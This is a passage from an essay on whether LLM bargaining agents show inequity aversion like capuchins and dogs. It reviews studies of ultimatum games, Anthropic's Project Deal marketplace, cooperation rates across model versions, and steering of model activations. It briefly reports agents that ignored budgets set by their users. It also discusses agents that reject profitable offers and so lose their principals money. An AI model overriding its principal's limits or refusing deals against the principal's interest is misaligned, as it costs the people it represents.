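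Even this design doesn't include the case that matters most for envy, a final offer that is profitable but visibly lopsided. The agent doesn't know its partner's limit (the lowest price a seller would take or the highest a buyer would pay), so it can tell whether it gains from a price but not how much its partner gains. Researchers could reveal that limit to some agents before the final offer and see whether they refuse more often. This would turn the haggling into an ultimatum game, with the same price offered in both conditions.

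An agent may also get the smaller share without facing a clearly unfair offer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that final agreements depended heavily on opening offers and much less on how much each side valued what they were bargaining over. The agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get more for themselves. An agent that starts from a bad opening offer and wins a few concessions may look like a successful negotiator while its principal gets very little.

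Some failures to agree are plain mistakes. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which agents sometimes reached deadlock although a deal would have benefited both sides, and sometimes ignored the budgets their users had set. Other apparent failures may be counting errors. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) first counted too few agreements for one of their two models because their software had missed some. After the correction, the models had reached agreement in 29 and 28 of their 30 free conversations (about 97% and 93%), and in every conversation under a structured protocol.

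People seem to reject lopsided deals more readily than AI agents do in at least one comparable setting. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people traded as if they followed unwritten rules of fairness, while programs built to maximize their gains had many of their offers rejected. A firm whose agent easily reaches deals with other agents could therefore see more of its offers rejected when the other side is a person.

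### A marketplace with real goods

The negotiations above were over invented goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude asked each person what they wanted to trade and at what price, and the agents then negotiated without human help. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

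Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market to compare models. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Claude Opus 4.5, which represented everyone else. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. The average price was about 20 dollars, so people with the weaker agent lost roughly 12 or 13% of the price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for 65 dollars and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for 38.

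Haiku's users also completed about two fewer deals each, but their agents didn't necessarily turn down more unfair offers. An agent in a market can ignore a poor offer and wait for a better one, as the apes with an outside option could. Over 500 items were on sale and most didn't sell, possibly for reasons unrelated to price. To measure refusals, researchers would need to count the offers an agent declined even though they met its user's stated limit, and check whether the agent had a better option.

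The people whose agents got worse prices didn't seem to mind. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. They saw their results from all four runs before ranking them, but didn't know which model had represented them in each run. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. Tossing a coin for each person would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

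## How training, instructions and incentives shape refusal

In Anthropic's market, people with weaker agents lost money, while the agents had nothing to lose. An animal bears the loss itself, so its refusal is some evidence of what it wants. A model may refuse because of the text it learned to predict, because of its post-training, or because someone told it to.

| | Capuchin or dog | Model answering a question about a game | Agent bargaining for a firm |
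| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who loses by a refusal | The animal | Nobody | The firm |
| What makes refusing cheaper | A full stomach | Only a change in the prompt | A better offer elsewhere |
| History with the other party | Often years | Whatever the prompt mentions | Whatever records the software supplies |
| Source of the tendency | Selection, upbringing, experience with people | Pretraining, post-training, prompt | The same, plus the firm's instructions |
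| Knowledge of these experiments | None | Probably extensive | Probably extensive |

Feeding a monkey before a test changes how much it loses by refusing food, and differences in feeding may explain why capuchins refuse in some laboratories but not in others. Researchers can't change a model's stakes this way, because telling it that each point is worth a thousand dollars changes only the text it receives.

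The "reward" that developers give a model during training is a number that the training software uses to adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In this respect, post-training is more like natural selection than like feeding an animal. A capuchin may refuse cucumber because refusing helped its ancestors get better partners, even though it never helps in the laboratory. A model may refuse a low offer because similar answers scored well in training, even if the refusal only costs its principal money. But developers can look up what they rewarded and change it, whereas biologists have to guess what selection favoured in capuchins.

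### Copying from text

A model trained on text about people rejecting unfair offers might reject them just by copying. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this kind of copying with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B whether they would accept coin-toss bets, such as winning 6 dollars on tails and losing 5 on heads, and estimated the weight each model gave to losses relative to gains, where 1 means they count equally.

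Without any added text, GPT-4o had a loss aversion weight of 1.09. Its weight rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper that reported a human average of 1.96, and was 1.04 after it read one that reported 1.07. Qwen showed a much smaller difference in the same direction, with a weight of 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. The models were copying behavior that the papers describe as a bias.

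However, the prompt in this experiment included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so a model that gave the same answers as the people described in the abstract may just have been following it. Another of their experiments is better evidence, because the models read about an invented study and then chose without being told to rely on it. Qwen's weight was 1.74 when the people in the study had avoided losses and about 0.94 when they had sought gains. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the study's size from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference.

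Yechiam and Tarabeih put the text in the prompt, so their results bear only indirectly on pretraining. By default, GPT-4o weighed losses only 1.09 times as heavily as gains, although its training text almost certainly included many papers reporting that people weigh losses about twice as heavily. This suggests that pretraining had a weak effect. Text about ultimatum games in the pretraining data may have just as little effect on a model's acceptance threshold, which would fit the apparent willingness of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to accept one dollar in a hundred.

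Text that an agent reads during a negotiation could matter more. An agent that looks up advice on fair offers might read that people usually reject offers of less than a third of the total, and start doing the same. The payoff it would lose by refusing should limit this. When Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that people preferred one of two equally valuable currencies, the models showed the same preference in 37.5% of runs if doing so didn't reduce the expected payoff, but in only 17% if it halved the payoff. An agent that rejects an offer loses all of it, so it should be least likely to copy people when the offer is large. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test bargaining, though.

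### Post-training and the developer

Developers train their models on broadly similar text but post-train them differently, so differences between the models may show the effects of post-training. The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in ten games that tested cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

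Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the sum as proposers in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Affonso also recorded how often responders rejected offers but doesn't report the rates. The dataset is public, so someone could work out each model's rejection threshold.

Cooperation rates changed a great deal between versions. Affonso describes a fall from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class. The table compares models of the same class.

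| Class of model | Cooperation, from older to newer versions |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

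OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while cooperation in its full-size models fell and then recovered. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, but its Pro model became less so between two consecutive versions. Capuchins don't change like this between experiments, but AI agents can, so a firm that has tested one version of an agent can't assume that the next will treat its suppliers the same way.

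Some of the differences between models come from whom they played. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 30 percentage points less than Anthropic's larger models. Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with capability, but the models also faced different opponents. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, while Haiku also played other small models, several of which nearly always defected. After the first round, the opponent's previous move was cooperative half the time for Haiku and 72% of the time for Opus 4.6. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each kind as it did in its own games, its cooperation after the first round would have risen from 37% to 51%, closing nearly half the gap. This calculation probably overcorrects, because some of the fixed strategies repay cooperation,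 so Opus's own choices partly explain why its opponents cooperated more.

Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. This apparent refusal to be exploited requires no sacrifice, because in the standard version of the game, a player whose partner defects gets 1 point by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Like the dogs that got no reward, a player that expects its partner to defect again has a selfish reason to stop cooperating.

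Affonso thinks Anthropic's constitutional training, which uses a written set of principles to judge a model's answers, may explain why its models are so consistent, but acknowledges that the data can't identify a cause. The models also differ in size, training text and much else. Comparing one model before and after post-training would be more informative. Affonso cites a study of moral decisions by Cheung and colleagues, which found that post-training amplified a bias towards inaction and introduced a bias in answers to yes-or-no questions. Either bias could affect whether an agent accepts or rejects an offer, even if the agent has no concern for fairness.

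### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also change a model's choices without retraining it or altering its prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what such a feature represents from the words it makes more likely.

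As a dictator dividing 100 dollars, the model gave away 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. Zhang and colleagues identified 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. They then kept the generous prompt but replaced some of these features' values with those recorded under the selfish one. Replacing values for the features most active in reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the features most active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review was positive.

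They combined the features into a single adjustment. Adding it to the model's activity made the model more generous, and subtracting it made the model more selfish. It also worked in other games. In a trust game, where one player sends money to another, the amount triples and the recipient may return some of it, the model sent 16.4% of its money by default, 43.2% with the adjustment added and 2.8% with it subtracted. In the ultimatum game, adding the adjustment raised both the model's offers and the minimum it would accept.

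The rise in the minimum is surprising if the adjustment represents altruism. A responder that cared about the other player's money would have more reason to accept a low offer, because rejecting it leaves the proposer with nothing. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a dictator's gift depends on beta and a responder's minimum on alpha, so the adjustment would have to increase both. It may instead push the model towards an even split, since some of the features make words such as "split" and "50" more likely.

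The adjustment may also just push the model towards larger numbers. In each of these games, the model answered with a number, and a higher number counted as more generous or fairer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles, where the adjustment had almost no effect. But each puzzle has a correct answer, which may be harder to shift than a free choice between 0 and 100. A stronger test would ask the model, as dictator, how much it would keep, because that number should fall if the adjustment makes the model more generous.

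Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, adjusted the responder's decision directly. Llama-3.3-70B accepted offers above about 30 tokens out of 100, and with an altruistic persona it accepted as little as 10. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it responded to different offers and found the direction that best separated acceptances from rejections. They could then set the acceptance threshold anywhere from about 30 to 60 tokens by pushing the activity along this direction.

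The default threshold of 30 is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' result for the same model, which suggested that it would accept an offer of zero when asked for its minimum. Either that inference was wrong, or the model's stated minimum poorly predicts which offers it accepts. The second possibility would be a problem for any firm that tests an agent by asking about its limits.

Inequity aversion also cannot produce a threshold of 60, since a responder that rejects 55 tokens is not objecting to getting less than the proposer. The direction Fan and colleagues found may represent the size of the offer, since the accepted offers were mostly large and the rejected ones mostly small. Pushing against it could make the model treat 55 tokens as it would normally treat 25. They could check this by finding the direction from offers of a single size that the model sometimes accepts and sometimes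 rejects.

The two groups also disagree about what altruism means for a responder. Fan and colleagues label acceptance as altruistic, while Zhang and colleagues' generous adjustment makes the model demand more. A firm that asked for a more altruistic agent could therefore get one that refuses less or more, depending on the method.

### Writing inequity aversion into the reward

The most direct way to produce an inequity-averse agent is to build the aversion into its training reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this at DeepMind years before people used language models as agents. Their agents were neural networks that learned to play simple video games by trial and error, in groups of five. Each was trained on a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula for several players:

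U = own reward − α × (average shortfall against the others) − β × (average excess over the others)

Both averages include all the other players, with those behind the agent counted as zero in the shortfall and those ahead counted as zero in the excess.

The original formula compares final payoffs, but in a video game players collect rewards at different moments. An agent that compared only the current moment would feel "behind" whenever somebody else picked an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player a running total e in which older rewards fade:

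e(now) = γλ × e(one step earlier) + reward(now)

Here γλ sets how slowly old rewards fade. The agents compared these running totals in the two penalty terms and could see every agent's total at every step.

In the game Cleanup, players earn points by picking apples, but apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back in an area where players have picked every apple. Players in both games can fine each other. Agents trained only to earn points for themselves failed to cooperate in either game.

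| Game | Agents that dislike having more | Agents that dislike having less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanup | Cooperation improves if enough agents have this aversion | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five have it | Large improvement, even when only one of five has it |

Hughes and colleagues attribute the result in Harvest to punishment. An agent that dislikes having less gets a penalty as soon as another player takes too many apples, and it can reduce the penalty by fining that player. Ordinary learning has trouble linking overharvesting to the shortage it causes much later, and the penalty provides an earlier signal. In Cleanup, an agent that dislikes having more gets less reward from picking apples while others clean.

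Their strongest results came with an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05. In an ultimatum game, an agent with an alpha of 5 would reject any offer below 5/11 of the sum, or about 45%, which is a stricter threshold than even the most envious people in Fehr and Schmidt's mix would apply. But in the capuchins' place, the same agent would never throw away the cucumber, because that would only put it further behind its partner. Training on this formula therefore produces agents that punish greedy partners but don't protest as the capuchins do.

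Inequity-averse agents need to know what the others receive, but negotiators often don't have this information. Research on this and other limits continued in 2026 with four papers. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* concerns cooperation between agents that can't observe each other's rewards. *Fairness over Equality* covers games with players in unequal positions, where equal rewards may not be fair. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* shapes rewards with an artificial form of guilt, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines fairness with altruism.

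### Training a language model on a chosen preference

Developers can give a language model a specific preference by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected examples. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model to match a chosen level of risk tolerance and found that its investment choices came very close to that level.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used a similar approach to train one agent to maximize its own payoff and another to follow a moral rule. The two agents behaved differently, though both sometimes acted against their own stated beliefs. The formula behind the training examples includes the weights alpha and beta, but both were set to zero for both agents, and the moral agent's preference came from a third weight. If, as usual, alpha and beta represent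 aversion to inequality, neither agent was trained to dislike it.

Developers could install an alpha in the same way. For an alpha of 1, they would generate many ultimatum offers and train the model to accept those above a third of the sum and reject the rest. They would then need to check what the model had learned, and the impunity game would be a good test. A model with an alpha of 1 should accept every positive offer there, because refusing only widens the gap. If it rejected offers below a third, it would have learned a cutoff rather than a dislike of having less than the other player.

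Training on bargaining profits should gradually eliminate refusals in one-off ultimatum games, because a responder scores something for every positive offer it accepts and nothing for rejecting. If its training partners raise their offers after a rejection, however, refusing can score well, and the model may learn to hold out for 30 or 40% even though its reward includes no penalty for inequality. To distinguish this model from an envious one, researchers could keep the amount it is offered the same and change only the proposer's share. An envious model would refuse more often as that share grew, while a profit-maximizer would not, unless a larger share suggested that the proposer could be persuaded to offer more.

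### Whether a refusal serves the principal

A principal can't give instructions for every choice an agent will face, and Buchanan and Foster point out that the model's default preferences determine the rest. All 12 models they tested were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so the same instructions could lead to different investments. A default threshold for accepting offers would work the same way. If a firm tells its agent only to "get a good deal", the model's default determines whether the agent accepts 20% of the gains.

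In a one-off deal with no alternative, rejecting a profitable offer wastes the principal's money. In repeated dealings it can be sound bargaining. Suppose a supplier offers to pass on 20 dollars of a 100-dollar saving, and the firm's agent refuses. With probability p, the supplier passes on 40 dollars in each of the next n deals. With probability q, the supplier stops dealing with the firm, which loses the 20 dollars it would have got in each of them. Otherwise the offers stay at 20 dollars. Refusing is worthwhile if

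20np − 20nq > 20

p − q > 1/n

With ten deals ahead, the chance of a better offer has to exceed the chance of losing the supplier by more than 10 percentage points. With two deals ahead, the gap has to be more than 50 points. Alpha, the dislike of having less, isn't part of this condition and would only distort the agent's decision. The agent needs a good estimate of how the supplier will react.

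An agent that refuses low offers can still be profitable if the other side knows in advance that it will refuse them. Suppose an agent refuses anything below 34 dollars, and suppliers who know this offer 34 while all others offer 20. The agent earns more than one that accepts 20 from every supplier only if at least 59% of suppliers know. A firm can get the same benefit by giving its agent a minimum price and announcing it, and it can lower the minimum if too many deals fail. An aversion built into the model is harder to adjust and, judging by the changes in cooperation between versions, an update might remove it.

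An agent that demands too little can also lose its principal money. Affonso included a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get it if the demands fit within the total. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41%. If two such models met, they would leave 18 to 36 tokens that neither principal would get. Across all the models, those that cooperated more in other games did not demand less in this one, so a firm can't judge how an agent will bargain from how well it cooperates.

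Buchanan and Foster found that reordering the options, or adding one that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The choice itself changed only when the model was close to indifferent. If the same is true of bargaining, a supplier might get an agent to accept a borderline offer by listing a worse one beside it.

People don't seem to mind if a machine refuses an offer on someone's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it was to reject each possible offer out of 10 in an ultimatum game. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the experiment measured what they thought others would find appropriate. Their ratings did not differ significantly between a person who rejected an offer and a language model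 that rejected one for a person (p = 0.17).

Participants rated the model's rejection of offers of 0 to 2 slightly lower, by about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The ratings also don't show what a principal would want. A participant may consider it proper to reject 2 out of 10 and still be annoyed if an agent's rejection lost them the 2.

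Participants thought it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a language model than one from another person, but only if the offer was 6 or more out of 10. This is odd, because such offers favour the person receiving them. Participants may have thought that the model had made a mistake and that taking advantage of it would be wrong. For low offers, the difference was not significant.

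In a separate experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how appropriate each of the 11 possible splits in a dictator game was. Participants still rated an even split the most appropriate, but they rated eight of the splits lower when a model had chosen them on someone's behalf. The difference was largest when the recipient got 4 out of 10.

Actual refusals seem to fit this pattern better than the ratings of rejection do. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues in which people raised their minimum acceptable offer when a language model was the proposer. They also cite another by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected unfavourable offers more often when they came from an AI system than from a person. A firm that lets an AI agent make low offers to people may therefore lose deals that a human negotiator would have closed on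 the same terms.
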